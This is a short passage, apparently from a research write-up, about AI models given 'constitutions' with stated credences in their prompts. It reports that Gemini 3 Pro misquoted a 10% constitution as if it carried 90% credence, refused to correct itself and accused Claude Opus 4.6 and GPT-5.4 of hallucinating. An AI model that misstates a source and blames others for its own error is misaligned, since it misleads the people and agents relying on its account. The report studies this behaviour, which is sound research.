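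The models saw the constitutions only in their prompts, so these results don't show what would happen if developers trained a model on one. But they show that a model can misread the weight it is supposed to give. In two group discussions using the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro misquoted it with language that fitted a 90% credence, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 replied by quoting the actual text. In one of the discussions, Gemini never corrected itself and accused the other two of hallucinating a more comfortable document. Later attempts to reproduce the error failed.
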